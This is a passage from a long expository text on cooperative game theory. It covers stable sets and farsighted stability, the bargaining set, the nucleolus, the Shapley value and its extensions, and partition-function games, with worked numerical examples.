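1. Take a division B, with player 3 short, that dominates A. By internal stability, B is not in the set. Some member C must therefore dominate B, and in C player 5 is short.
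2. Take a division D, with player 1 short, that dominates C. D is not in the set either, so some member E must dominate it, and in E player 3 is short.
3. E pays players 7 and 9 more than D does, and D pays them more than A does. So E also dominates A, although both are in the set.

This contradicts internal stability, so the game has no stable set.

Lucas's game has a core but no stable set. Lucas and Rabie showed in *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* (1982) that some games with 14 or more players have neither. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had found stable sets for all three-player games, and Bondareva and two colleagues proved in 1979 that every four-player game with transferable utility has one. The question appears to be open for games with five to nine players.

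Lucas's game disproves the conjecture that every game has a stable set. Its values are highly contrived, so it does not suggest that stable sets are rare in practice.

### Harsanyi's objection and farsighted domination

In 1974 the economist John Harsanyi argued that stable sets rest on short-sighted reasoning. A stable set may contain a division x even though some coalition could replace it with y. The justification is that y would not last. Harsanyi objected that the coalition may not want y to last. If another coalition will then replace y with z, and the first coalition prefers z to x, it has good reason to replace x with y.

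Ray and Vohra illustrate the objection with an example by Licun Xue. Two players are in situation a, where each gets 1. Only player 1 can move from a to b, where both get 0, and only player 2 can move from b to c, where both get 10. The stable set is a and c, because player 1 loses by moving to b. But if player 1 looks one step further, they will move to b so that player 2 can move to c.

Foresight can also deter a move. A firm that leaves the three-firm cartel earns more until one of the other two also leaves, after which the first firm earns less than it did in the cartel. If the firms must share equally within each cartel, a firm that foresees this will stay.

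To capture this kind of reasoning, Harsanyi changed the definition of domination. A division y *farsightedly dominates* x if a chain of moves leads from x to y and every coalition that moves prefers y to the position it moves from, whatever it gets in between. Harsanyi also considered a stricter version, in which each move must also bring an immediate gain. If stable sets are defined with farsighted domination, his objection no longer applies, because internal stability then rules out any set in which a coalition could profit by starting a chain from one accepted division to another.

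In some games, foresight makes no difference. In J. S. Jordan's pillage games (2006), coalitions take wealth by force, and a coalition's power depends on what its members own. Ray and Vohra explain that the coalition that starts a farsighted chain of moves must be stronger than all those who will eventually lose from it, so it could impose the final division immediately.

Foresight makes a large difference in Lucas's game. Diamantoudi and Xue show that the game has exactly one stable set under Harsanyi's stricter version and several under the looser one. Their proof uses chains like the one below, which starts from division A and ends in the core.

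| | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Players 1, 4, 7 and 9 move | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Players 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 move | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Players 1, 4, 7 and 9 earn 2 together, which is enough for them to make the first move, and all four end up with more than they had in A. The odd-numbered players can then earn 4 together, or 0.8 each. So a core division now dominates A, and the circle no longer matters.

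The first move in this chain is questionable, however, because players 1, 4, 7 and 9 set the payoffs of the six players they leave behind. They cut players 3 and 5 from 1 to 0.5, and they assign the six a total of 3, though the six can earn only 1 on their own.

### Deviators who decide what others get

Von Neumann and Morgenstern let a coalition move to any imputation that gives its own members something they can secure, whatever it gives the outsiders. The outsiders' payoffs did not matter while each objection was a single step, but in a longer chain those payoffs determine who will move next.

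Ray and Vohra show how much this matters in a game with three players, where any pair earns 3, all three together earn 6 and a single player earns nothing. Equal shares of 2 are well inside the core. Under Harsanyi's definition, the division (1, 1, 4) farsightedly dominates them:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Player 3 leaves | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 leaves | 0 | 0 | 6 |
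| Players 1 and 2 form a pair | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Player 3 leaves, takes player 2's share and gives it to player 1. Then player 2 leaves and gives everything to player 3. Finally, players 1 and 2 accept 1 each, although they could earn 3, while player 3 gets 4 alone. Every mover gains compared with the position they leave, so the chain meets the definition, but nobody could carry it out.

Sylvain Béal, Jacques Durieu and Philippe Solal proved in 2008 that if any coalition smaller than the full group can earn something, each stable set of Harsanyi's looser kind contains just one imputation. That imputation must give every member of some smaller coalition a positive amount, and these amounts must total no more than the coalition could earn alone. So (1, 1, 4) forms a stable set by itself, but (2, 2, 2) does not.

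Ray and Vohra's *farsighted stable set* requires more realistic moves. They describe a situation by its coalition structure as well as its payoffs, and each coalition can divide only what it earns. A coalition that moves may choose how to divide its own earnings, but it can't change the membership or payoffs of coalitions that none of its members left.

With these rules, equal shares can overturn (1, 1, 4) instead. Player 1 leaves and gets nothing. Players 2 and 3 now earn 3 between them, so at least one of them has less than 2, and that player leaves too. Everyone is now alone with nothing, and all three can agree to take 2 each. Similar chains lead to equal shares from every other starting point, so (2, 2, 2) is a farsighted stable set by itself.

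Ray and Vohra prove that, in superadditive games, this holds for the whole interior of the core, meaning every division that gives each smaller coalition strictly more than it could earn alone. The core is defined by looking only one step ahead, yet these divisions also withstand much longer chains of moves. However, the players' foresight does not narrow the choice among them. In the towns' game, savings of 10, 5 and 5 form a farsighted stable set, and so do savings of 8, 6 and 6. The theory gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

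An interior is not always necessary. A single division can form a farsighted stable set exactly when it is *separable*. A division is separable if it wastes nothing and if, whenever some separate coalitions can earn their members' payments without the others, some coalition among the remaining players can too. In Lucas's game, the core division that gives 0.9 to each odd-numbered player and 0.1 to each even-numbered player is separable, because only the five pairs can earn their payments alone, and if some of them do, the remaining pairs still can. So Lucas's game has a farsighted stable set even when deviators cannot change outsiders' shares.

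The majority game has no separable division, but the three divisions in which two players split the total equally form a farsighted stable set. If players 1 and 2 have 1/2 each, only player 3 would gain from moving to either of the other two divisions, and player 3 needs player 1 or player 2 to make the change.

In the glove market, by contrast, the cartel's stable set is no longer stable with foresight, because one of its divisions can lead to another. When the right-glove owner has 0.5 and the others have 0.25 each, the right-glove owner can refuse to trade, which leaves everyone with nothing, and all three can then agree on 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Ray and Vohra show that each farsighted stable set fixes the right-glove owner's share at some number between 0 and 1 and lets the other two split the rest in any way. This assumes that, when a player leaves a coalition, the remaining members all gain,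 all lose or all stay the same.

Suppose that all three together can earn 1.01, while a matching pair still earns 1. The core then has an interior, and the only farsighted stable sets left are single divisions from that interior, all of which give the right-glove owner more than 0.99. Increasing the total by one per cent therefore changes the owner's predicted share from almost any amount to nearly everything. We could rely on such a prediction only if we could measure the worth of each coalition very precisely.

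### Hopes, fears and shared forecasts

Farsighted domination also lets players be too optimistic. *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set* (Vohra and Ray, 2018) adds a fourth situation, d, to Xue's example. From b, player 2 can now move to c, where both players get 10, or to d, where player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 20.

The only farsighted stable set consists of c and d. It excludes a because player 1 could move to b and player 2 could continue to c, and both would gain. But from b, player 2 would choose d instead, so a sensible player 1 would stay at a. The definition requires only that player 2 prefer c to staying at b, not that c be player 2's best move.

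Michael Chwe's *largest consistent set*, from *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, instead assumes that coalitions are cautious. They act in public, cannot make binding contracts, and consider that others may keep reacting to their moves without limit. A set is *consistent* if it contains exactly the situations from which every possible move could lead, at once or through a farsighted chain, to a situation in the set where some member of the moving coalition is no better off. The largest consistent set contains all the others.

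In the example with four situations, Chwe's largest consistent set contains a, c and d. Player 1 rightly stays at a to avoid ending at d. If player 2's payoff at d were 5 instead of 20, player 2 would choose c, so player 1 should leave a. Chwe's set would still contain a, because player 2 prefers d to staying at b, so d remains a possible end. Situations outside the set are poor candidates for stability, but many inside it may be there only because of unlikely threats.

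Both problems arise because players can imagine whichever continuation suits the definition. In 2017, Bhaskar Dutta and Rajiv Vohra proposed *rational expectations* as a remedy, under which all players share one forecast of what happens next from every situation. They also required *maximality*, so the coalition that moves must have no better move available. If player 2 gets 20 at d, everyone expects a move from b to d, so player 1 stays at a. If player 2 gets only 5 at d, everyone expects a move from b to c, so player 1 leaves a.

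A stronger condition also requires that no coalition sharing a member with the one expected to move could do better by moving differently. Vohra and Ray use the strictest version, *absolute maximality*, under which no coalition can gain by interrupting. They let the forecast depend on how the players reached the current situation, so the same situation can lead to a different outcome if an unexpected move produced it.

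Their main theorem says that a farsighted stable set passes this test if it has two properties:

- If a player gets more in one accepted division than in another, a third accepted division holds that player to the lower payoff and gives everybody else at least as much as the higher-paying division did.
- No coalition that exists in one accepted situation gets more for all its members there than in another accepted situation.

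With the first property, a player who departs from the forecast can be punished without hurting the others. The equal pair splits of the majority game have this property. If player 1 gets 1/2 with player 2, the split between players 2 and 3 leaves player 1 with nothing and no one else worse off. In the parliament with one large and three small parties, the stable divisions described earlier lack this property. When the three small parties govern together, no accepted division gives one of them nothing and still gives the other two 1/3 each. The set may still pass the test, because the two properties are sufficient but not necessary. A set with a single division, such as equal shares in the game with a total of 6, always passes.

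The theorem needs a correction because Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a lemma on which the published proof depends. He shows that the lemma holds under the extra condition that, when some members leave a coalition, the new groups and payoffs of those left behind do not depend on players outside that coalition.

### What is known about existence

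It is easier to prove that a farsighted solution exists if the solution rules out few outcomes or allows unrealistic moves. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007) proves that the largest consistent set, which rules out little, is non-empty in every game with transferable utility. Harsanyi's stable sets also exist in almost all of these games, but only because deviators can set the payoffs of players outside their coalition.

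Ray and Vohra's farsighted stable set exists in every superadditive game whose core has an interior. Vohra and Ray add that, under mild restrictions, voting games have one that also satisfies absolute maximality. Newton's correction also applies to this result, because it uses Ray and Vohra's theorem.

In a hedonic game, each player ranks only the coalitions they might belong to, and there is nothing to divide. If no player is indifferent between two coalitions, every coalition structure in the core is a farsighted stable set by itself. But the core may be empty, and the three roommates have no farsighted stable set either. If 1 and 2 share, only person 3 would gain from a switch to the pairing of 1 and 3, and person 3 can't start it alone. The same holds for the other pairings, so longer chains of moves create no new dominance, and the three pairings still dominate one another in the same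 circle.

The roommates cannot pay each other, so their case does not settle whether every game with transferable utility has a farsighted stable set. Ray and Vohra suspected that every such game does, but they left the question open in 2015, and the later papers discussed here do not answer it.

More recent work also looks for conditions on preferences that guarantee a solution. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) considers players who look only one step ahead and care about how everyone else is grouped. It identifies the core when the structures that players rank highest fit together so that no coalition can block one by moving to another. A weaker condition is enough for what the paper calls a stable set, and one example with six players has such a set but no core.

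## Solutions that always exist: the bargaining set, the nucleolus and the Shapley value

Some games have no core and some have no stable set, because both solutions require more stability than those games allow. The bargaining set, the nucleolus and the Shapley value exist far more widely because they require less. One game is enough to show what each of them gives up in return. Firms A, B and C earn nothing alone, but can earn these amounts together:

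| Firms | Earnings |
|---|---|
| A and B | 12 |
| A and C | 16 |
| B and C | 20 |
| All three | 21 |

The game has no core. The amounts the three pairs can earn add up to 48, and each firm belongs to two pairs. A core division would therefore have to total at least 24, but the firms have only 21 to divide.

### The bargaining set

The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced the bargaining set in 1964. They start from a coalition structure that has already formed and ask whether anyone has a good argument for a larger share.

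Suppose that all three firms work together and take 7 each. C argues that A gets too much, because C could work with B instead, give B 9 and keep 11. To keep its 7, A would have to work with B and match the 9. That would take 16, but A and B earn only 12 together, so A has no answer and C's argument is good.

The general definition has two parts:

- An *objection* by player i against player j, a member of the same coalition, names a group that includes i but not j. It also proposes a division of that group's worth that gives every member more than they get now.
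- A *counter-objection* by j names a group that includes j but not i. It must give each member at least their current payoff, and it must match the objection's offer to anyone who received one.

The *bargaining set* consists of the divisions at which every objection has a counter-objection. If all three firms work together, the only such division is 3 for A, 7 for B and 11 for C. The table shows why this division qualifies. Each row lists the most that each of the other firms could offer one firm without taking a smaller share itself.

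| Firm that the others compete for | Best offers |
|---|---|
| A | 5 from B, 5 from C |
| B | 9 from A, 9 from C |
| C | 13 from A, 13 from B |

C gains from objecting only if it keeps more than 11, so it must offer B less than 9, which A can match. The same holds for every other objection.

The bargaining set also gives payoffs for the other coalition structures. If only A and B work together, they split their 12 as 4 and 8. A and C would split 16 as 4 and 12, and B and C would split 20 as 8 and 12. But the definition doesn't indicate which structure will form. Each firm gets 1 less in the grand coalition than in any pair, so any two firms could gain a total of 2 by leaving together.

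The definition also stops after one reply. If A answers C's objection by teaming up with B, C is left with nothing and would presumably make B a better offer. Harsanyi's complaint about stable sets, that players should look further ahead, applies here too.

In games that have a core, the bargaining set contains all of it, because nobody can object to a core division. In these games, the bargaining set therefore never narrows the choice more than the core does.

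Morton Davis, Maschler and Bezalel Peleg proved in the 1960s that the bargaining set is never empty under three conditions:

- Utility is transferable.
- Each coalition in the given structure earns at least as much as its members would earn separately.
- Single players object to single players. Aumann and Maschler also considered objections by groups against groups, and that version has no such guarantee.

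The three roommates show why the first condition matters. Person 1 prefers to share with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1. If 1 and 2 share, person 2 can object by proposing to move in with 3. Person 1 could reply only by sharing with 3, which person 1 likes less than sharing with 2, so person 1 has no counter-objection. The other two pairings fail in the same way. Only the structure in which everyone lives alone passes, and only because nobody in it has a partner to object to.

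### The nucleolus

In 1969 David Schmeidler proposed a solution that always gives a single division. For a division x, the *excess* of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S), where x(S) is the total that the members of S receive. A positive excess is the amount they could gain by leaving, so we can read it as the size of their complaint. If the excess is negative, they would lose by leaving.

We compare two divisions by listing each one's excesses from largest to smallest. The division whose largest excess is smaller is better. If the largest excesses are equal, we compare the second largest, and so on. The *nucleolus* is the best imputation by this comparison.

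| Division among A, B and C | Excess of A and B | Excess of A and C | Excess of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5, 7, 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3, 7, 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The three pairs' excesses always add up to 48 − 42 = 6, so the largest must be at least 2. It is 2 only if all three are equal, which gives the shares 3, 7 and 11. The nucleolus is therefore the same division that we found with the bargaining set.

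Other games need a second round. Suppose that A and B could earn 18 together, the other pairs nothing, and all three 20. Giving C a share of 1 makes the excess of C and the excess of the pair A and B both −1, and any other share would raise one of them. A and B could still split the remaining 19 in many ways without changing the largest excess. The next largest excesses are those of A alone and B alone, and the larger of these is smallest when A and B get 9.5 each.

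Arin (2010), in *Monotonic core solutions*, states that the nucleolus exists whenever the game has an imputation, and that it lies in the core whenever the core is not empty. A core division is one at which no coalition has a positive excess. If such a division exists, the nucleolus must also be in the core, because it makes the largest excess as small as possible. There is only one nucleolus because if two different divisions tied for the best list of excesses, their average would have a better list than either.

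The nucleolus also gives a short proof that the bargaining set is not empty when all players work together. Suppose that at the nucleolus player i had an objection against j, and j had no reply. Then j must be getting more than j could get alone, because otherwise staying alone would be a reply. The objecting coalition must also have a larger excess than every coalition that includes j but not i, since a coalition with an excess at least as large could match the offers. So j could transfer a small amount to i, which would lower the objecting coalition's excess and raise only smaller ones. That would improve the list of excesses, which is impossible because the nucleolus already has the best list.

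When the core is empty, the nucleolus spreads the instability as evenly as possible but doesn't remove it. B and C together get 18 at the nucleolus and could earn 20 on their own. As with the least core, which always contains the nucleolus, they gain by leaving unless leaving costs them at least 2.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's solution of 1953 does not use complaints at all. As described earlier, the *Shapley value* gives each player their average contribution over all the orders in which the players can join. In the formula that Serrano gives, player i receives

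φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where n is the number of players, |S| is the number in coalition S, and the sum runs over all coalitions S that include i. The second bracket is what i adds by completing S. The first is the share of orders in which i does so: the other members of S come first, in any of (|S| − 1)! orders, and the players outside S come last, in any of (n − |S|)! orders.

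Firm A adds 0 if it joins first, which happens in two of the six orders. It adds 12 if it joins second, after B, 16 if it joins second, after C, and 21 − 20 = 1 in the two orders where it joins last. Its average is (12 + 16 + 1 + 1)/6 = 5. The same calculation gives B 7 and C 9.

Shapley did not simply assume that players should receive their average contribution. He proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

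- *Efficiency*: the payments add up to v(N).
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment.
- *Dummy player*: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if we add two games together, each player's payment is the sum of their payments in the two games.

The argument that the axioms leave only one answer starts with a simple kind of game, in which a certain group earns a fixed amount if all its members take part, and nobody earns anything otherwise. Players outside the group are dummies and get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency these shares add up to the whole amount. The first three axioms therefore determine the shares in every game of this kind.

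Every other game can be written as a sum of such games in exactly one way. The firms' game has four parts, one for each pair and one for all three firms. The last part is negative because the pairs' parts add up to 48, while all three firms together earn only 21.

| Part of the game | Amount | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires A and B | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Requires A and C | 16 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
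| Requires B and C | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Requires all three | −27 | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Sum | 21 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Additivity then forces the payments in the bottom row.

The nucleolus satisfies three of the Shapley value's four axioms, all except additivity. Serrano considers additivity the least compelling of the four as a principle of fairness, because it mainly keeps the calculation simple. In 1985, H. Peyton Young characterized the Shapley value without it. He showed that the value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a player's payment depend only on what that player adds to each coalition.

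### The glove market

The earlier glove market shows most clearly what we give up to guarantee that a solution exists and is unique. One player owns a right glove, two players own a left glove each, and a matching pair sells for 1. When the players join one at a time, the player who completes the pair adds 1 and the others add nothing.

| Order of joining | Who adds 1 |
|---|---|
| Right, first left, second left | First left |
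| Right, second left, first left | Second left |
| First left, right, second left | Right |
| Second left, right, first left | Right |
| First left, second left, right | Right |
| Second left, first left, right | Right |

The right-glove owner's Shapley value is 2/3, and each left-glove owner's is 1/6. The only division in the core gives the right-glove owner 1 and the others nothing.

A coalition can therefore block the value. The right-glove owner and one left-glove owner get 5/6 between them, but they can sell a pair for 1 without the third player. If they split that 3/4 and 1/4, both gain. The four axioms don't rule this out, because none of them concerns what a coalition could get by leaving. The value is sure to lie in the core only in special classes of games, such as the convex games described earlier.

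On the other hand, the Shapley value avoids the core's sudden jumps. With 1,001 left gloves and 1,000 right ones, the core gives everything to the right-glove owners. The Shapley value gives them about 0.51 each and the left-glove owners about 0.49 each, which seems to better describe how much the two sides need each other.

### Young's theorem on the core and incentives

The nucleolus is in the core whenever the core is non-empty, and the Shapley value never reduces a player's payoff because that player contributes more. With enough players, no rule has both properties.

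For a fixed set of players, a core rule picks one core division in every game with transferable utility and a non-empty core. The rule is *coalitionally monotonic* if, whenever one coalition's worth rises and every other coalition's worth stays the same, no member of that coalition gets less. Young proved in 1985 that no core rule is coalitionally monotonic if there are five or more players. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended this to four players and showed that infinitely many coalitionally monotonic core rules exist for three.

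A short proof for four players uses games that Arin uses for a related theorem. These games also describe a glove market. Two players each own a left glove, the other two each own a right glove, and a pair sells for 12, so the four together earn 24.

1. Give one left-glove owner, call her Lena, a second left glove. This raises the worth of only one coalition, Lena and the two right-glove owners, from 12 to 24. Every other group earns what it did before.
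2. There are now three left gloves and two right ones. The only core division gives each right-glove owner 12 and the left-glove owners nothing, so Lena gets 0.
3. Lena belongs to the coalition whose worth rose, so a monotonic rule cannot have given her more than 0 before she got the extra glove.
4. The same argument works for each of the other three owners. The rule must therefore have given all four of them 0 or less in the original market, although there was 24 to divide.

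The theorem describes a real incentive problem. Under any core rule, there are cases where a group becomes more productive and at least one of its members ends up with less. Lena, for example, would be better off if she threw her second glove away.

The result does not apply if we consider only convex games, where the Shapley value meets both requirements. It also does not rule out weaker guarantees. The *per capita nucleolus* divides each coalition's excess by its number of members before ranking the complaints. Arin notes that it never reduces anyone's share when only the grand coalition's total rises, whereas the ordinary nucleolus can, even in convex games.

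But the per capita nucleolus fails a slightly harder test, because a player's share can fall even when every coalition that earns more includes that player. In another of Arin's games, player 1 and any four of the other five players earn 4 together, all six earn 10, and every other coalition earns nothing. The per capita nucleolus gives 5 to player 1 and 1 to each of the others. If the group without player 6 earns 8 instead of 4, and all six earn 12 instead of 10, player 1's share falls to about 4.1. The core does not require this loss, because player 1 could receive as much as 12 in the new game without any coalition blocking. Arin leaves open whether some other core rule avoids every such loss that the core does not require.

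### When players cannot pay each other

The Shapley value adds up amounts that different players receive, so those amounts need a common unit. If players can pay each other in money, money is that unit. Without such payments there is no common unit, because multiplying all of one player's utility numbers by 100 changes any sum over players but still describes the same preferences.

Shapley suggested a way around this in 1969. The analyst gives each player's utility a weight, calculates the Shapley value as if players could transfer the weighted utilities, and then checks whether the players can reach the resulting division without any transfers. If they can't, the analyst tries other weights.

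Suppose two people bargain. Both get 0 if they disagree, and if the first gets x, the second can get at most 27 − x². With equal weights, their highest total is 27.25, at x = 0.5. An equal split would give each about 13.6, which is more than the first person can ever get. If each unit of the first person's utility counts six times, the highest weighted total is 36, at x = 3, and an equal split gives each 18. The first person's 18 is 3 units before weighting, and the second can then get 27 − 3² = 18, so they can reach this split.

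It is also the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950 for two people who must agree or get nothing. That solution maximises the product of the two gains, here x(27 − x²), which is highest at x = 3.

With three or more players, the weights can produce misleading results. In a 1980 example by Alvin Roth, players 1 and 2 can form a pair and get 1/2 each. If either pairs with player 3 instead, that player gets less, for example 0.1, and player 3 gets 0.9. All three together can only choose one of these pairs, possibly by lottery. Players 1 and 2 do best with each other. With equal weights, however, every pair has a total of 1, so the pretended game is the majority game, and Shapley's method gives each player 1/3. The method treats player 3 as an attractive partner because player 3 could give player 1 or 2 part of the 0.9, but the rules of the actual game forbid such transfers.

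Serrano lists three main ways to extend the Shapley value to games without transfers: Shapley's own, John Harsanyi's from 1963, and Maschler and Guillermo Owen's from 1992. All three give the Shapley value when utility is transferable, but they can differ when it is not. Each has its own set of axioms, so the axiomatic method no longer gives a single answer.

### Harsanyi's general solution

Harsanyi's version, the most ambitious of the three, starts from the same parts into which we divided the firms' game. He called their amounts *dividends*. The members of each coalition receive equal dividends, measured in weighted utility, and a player's payoff is the sum of their dividends from all the coalitions they belong to. The weights must be such that the final outcome also has the highest total weighted utility. Harsanyi also let each coalition and the players outside it threaten each other,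 so the solution covers games in which groups can harm others.

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on the online forum LessWrong, reached the same solution in a different way in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*. The series starts from the *CoCo value* (short for "cooperative-competitive"), which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai defined for two players who can pay each other. The players choose the actions that give the highest total payoff and split it equally. They then consider a contest in which each tries to maximise their own payoff minus the other's. The player who would be ahead in that contest receives half of the lead from the other's share.

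For example, suppose a farm and a factory earn 10 each, and the factory could release smoke that costs it nothing but destroys the farm's 10. In the contest, the factory would release the smoke and lead by 10. The CoCo value therefore gives the factory 15 and the farm 5, which means the farm pays the factory 5 not to release the smoke.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a later post in the series, explains that with more players, every coalition has such a contest with everyone outside it. The Shapley value then combines the results of these contests. If players cannot pay each other, weights on their utilities replace money.

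The series' summary, *Unifying Bargaining*, says it proves that the CoCo value, the Shapley value and the Nash bargaining solution are "all equivalent". More exactly, they are special cases of Harsanyi's solution, which gives the Shapley value when coalitions simply earn their worth, the Nash solution when two people must agree or get nothing, and the CoCo value when two people can pay and harm each other. This is a real achievement, and it answers the complaint that the three solutions are unrelated.

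However, the solution is general only in the range of games it covers. In the glove market it agrees with the Shapley value and gives the right-glove owner 2/3, so the same two players can still gain by leaving. It also assumes that all the players reach one agreement, so it cannot predict who will team up with whom.

The solution also doesn't always give a single answer. In games without transfers, more than one set of weights may meet the conditions, and each can lead to a different outcome. Players who agree to use the solution may then still have to bargain over which outcome to choose. They could apply the solution again to that choice, and if each round guarantees everyone a better result in case talks fail, less and less remains in dispute. But the new problem may also have several solutions, and a stubborn player can threaten to wreck the whole agreement over the little that remains.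 Harsanyi thought that with many players an outcome might last because nobody could work out a better alternative, which is plausible but has little to do with the solution's logic.

Another difficulty is that a player can increase its payoff by finding new ways to harm others, even if it never uses them. If the smoke could leave the farm with a loss of 10, for example, the factory's lead in the contest would be 20, and the factory would get everything. In a later post, Diffractor looks for a solution that rewards such threats less.

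### Aumann's defence of many solutions

Perhaps it is a mistake to want a single solution. In *What is game theory trying to accomplish?* (1985), Aumann argued that we should judge a solution mainly by the insights it produces when people apply it, and less by how plausible its definition looks, according to the passage quoted in the blog post *Aumann's survey* (2005). In 1987 he wrote of the core, stable sets, the Shapley value and the nucleolus that "they are indicators, not predictions". On this view, we don't have to choose between the core and the Shapley value in the glove market, because they measure different things. The core shows what happens if the left-glove owners undercut each other without limit, and the Shapley value shows how much each glove contributes on average.

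Nau (2008), in *Notes for class #5*, quotes Aumann's remark and objects that most applied work uses a solution to make a strong prediction. The objection is fair, because someone who wants to know what the right-glove owner will be paid needs one number, and the indicators range from 2/3 to 1.

One can defend both numbers as predictions by connecting them to different bargaining rules. In Perry and Reny's procedure, described earlier, anyone may propose a deal to any group, and the right-glove owner gets everything. Serrano describes another procedure, by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, that leads to the Shapley value. In its simplest form, a randomly chosen player makes a proposal to all the others. If anyone refuses, the proposer leaves with nothing and the rest continue.

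| Proposer | Right-glove owner gets | First left-glove owner gets | Second left-glove owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-glove owner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First left-glove owner | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second left-glove owner | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

When the right-glove owner proposes, the others accept 0, because they can sell nothing if that owner leaves. When a left-glove owner proposes, the other two must be offered 1/2 each, because they can expect that much if the proposer leaves. The average of these payoffs over the three possible proposers is the Shapley value. The result depends on a rule that every proposal must include all the players still present. This rule prevents the right-glove owner from making a private deal with one left-glove owner that would give both more than their Shapley values.

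So the two solutions do answer different questions, but a forecaster must first find out which question applies, and the characteristic function doesn't contain that information. Aumann's defence works better for fair division. An arbitrator who divides the cost of an airport or rates the power of parties in a parliament can decide which principles matter and choose the rule that satisfies them.

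Stability still matters to an arbitrator if the parties are free to leave. Suppose the three firms ask for a fair division, and A receives 5, B 7 and C 9. B and C receive 16 together, but they could earn 20 without A. The award will last only if the firms agreed in advance to be bound by it, or if a law or the cost of separating keeps them together.

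## When one coalition's payoff depends on the others

A characteristic function gives each coalition a single worth. This works for the three towns, because East and West save 10 by sharing a plant whatever South does. It doesn't work for rival firms, because a cartel earns less if its competitors undercut it. It also doesn't work for public goods such as clean air, which people can enjoy without contributing, or for arms races, where two allied states may be safe only if their rivals are divided. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, adds customs unions and environmental agreements. In all these cases, players cooperate within their coalition and compete with everyone outside it.

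In 1963 William Lucas, who constructed the ten-player game without a stable set, and Robert Thrall proposed a richer description called a *partition function*, which gives a coalition's worth for each way the other players may be grouped. The earlier cartel of three identical firms, where the price is 12 minus total output, shows how it works. A single seller does best with 6 units at a price of 6. Two competing sellers produce 4 units each and the price is 4, while three produce 3 each and the price is 3.

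| How the firms are grouped | Worth of each coalition |
|---|---|
| All three together | 36 |
| A pair and a single firm | 16 for the pair, 16 for the single firm |
| Each firm alone | 9 for each firm |

The price of this realism is a longer description. For ten players, a characteristic function needs 1,023 numbers and a partition function 562,595.

### What will the outsiders do?

A partition function doesn't settle what a coalition can expect if it breaks away, because that depends on how the others respond. Theorists have often dealt with this by making an assumption about the outsiders, which turns the game back into one with a characteristic function. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, compare five such assumptions:

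- *Alpha* (α): the coalition acts first, and the outsiders then do whatever hurts it most.
- *Beta* (β): the outsiders act first, again to hurt the coalition, and the coalition responds.
- *Gamma* (γ): the outsiders split into single players, and everyone responds optimally to everyone else.
- *Delta* (δ): the outsiders stay together, and the two sides respond optimally to each other.
- *Lambda* (λ): the outsiders split up as under gamma, but the coalition commits itself before they act.

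The penalty kick shows how the alpha and beta values differ. A kicker who must choose a direction in advance can count on 5 goals in 10, which is the alpha value. If the kicker can see what the keeper does before choosing, that rises to 8, the beta value. In the cartel the two values are equal, because outsiders can always produce 12 units and push the price to zero.

| Assumption | Worth of one firm | Worth of two firms | Core of the cartel |
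|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha or beta | 0 | 0 | Every division of the 36 |
| Gamma | 9 | 16 | Every division that gives each firm at least 9 |
| Lambda | 12 | 18 | Only 12 for each firm |
| Delta | 16 | 16 | Empty |

The core for the same three firms is therefore very large, smaller, a single division, or empty, depending on what a firm that leaves expects the others to do.

Alpha and beta are hard to defend here. They allow a division that gives one firm all 36, because they assume the other two would earn nothing if they left. But a firm that floods the market to punish a deserter also earns nothing. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, see no reason why outsiders should behave "in this bloodthirsty fashion", or why anyone should fear that they will.

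Lambda has a different problem, which is that it assumes each coalition would move first, and they can't all do so. In a two-player game that Chakrabarti and colleagues describe, each player could earn 1/4 by moving first, but together they can earn a total of only 1/4, so the core is empty.

The choice between gamma and delta depends on whether the remaining players prefer to separate or stay together. If one firm leaves the cartel, the other two earn a total of 16 if they stay together and 18 if they separate. They will separate, so gamma gives the right forecast. In the next game, the remaining players prefer to stay together.

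### Maskin's public-good game

*How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?* (Maskin, 2016) describes three players who can produce a public good in groups. If two of them form a pair, the third benefits from what the pair produces without contributing.

| How the players are grouped | Worth of each coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 together | 24 | 24 |
| 2 and 3 together, 1 alone | 14 and 9 | 23 |
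| 1 and 3 together, 2 alone | 13 and 9 | 22 |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | 12 and 9 | 21 |
| Everyone alone | 0 each | 0 |

Maskin argues that the grand coalition won't form, even though it produces the most. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 arrive at one bargaining site in that order. Player 1 can try to sign up player 2 before player 3 arrives. How much player 1 must offer depends on what happens if the two don't agree.

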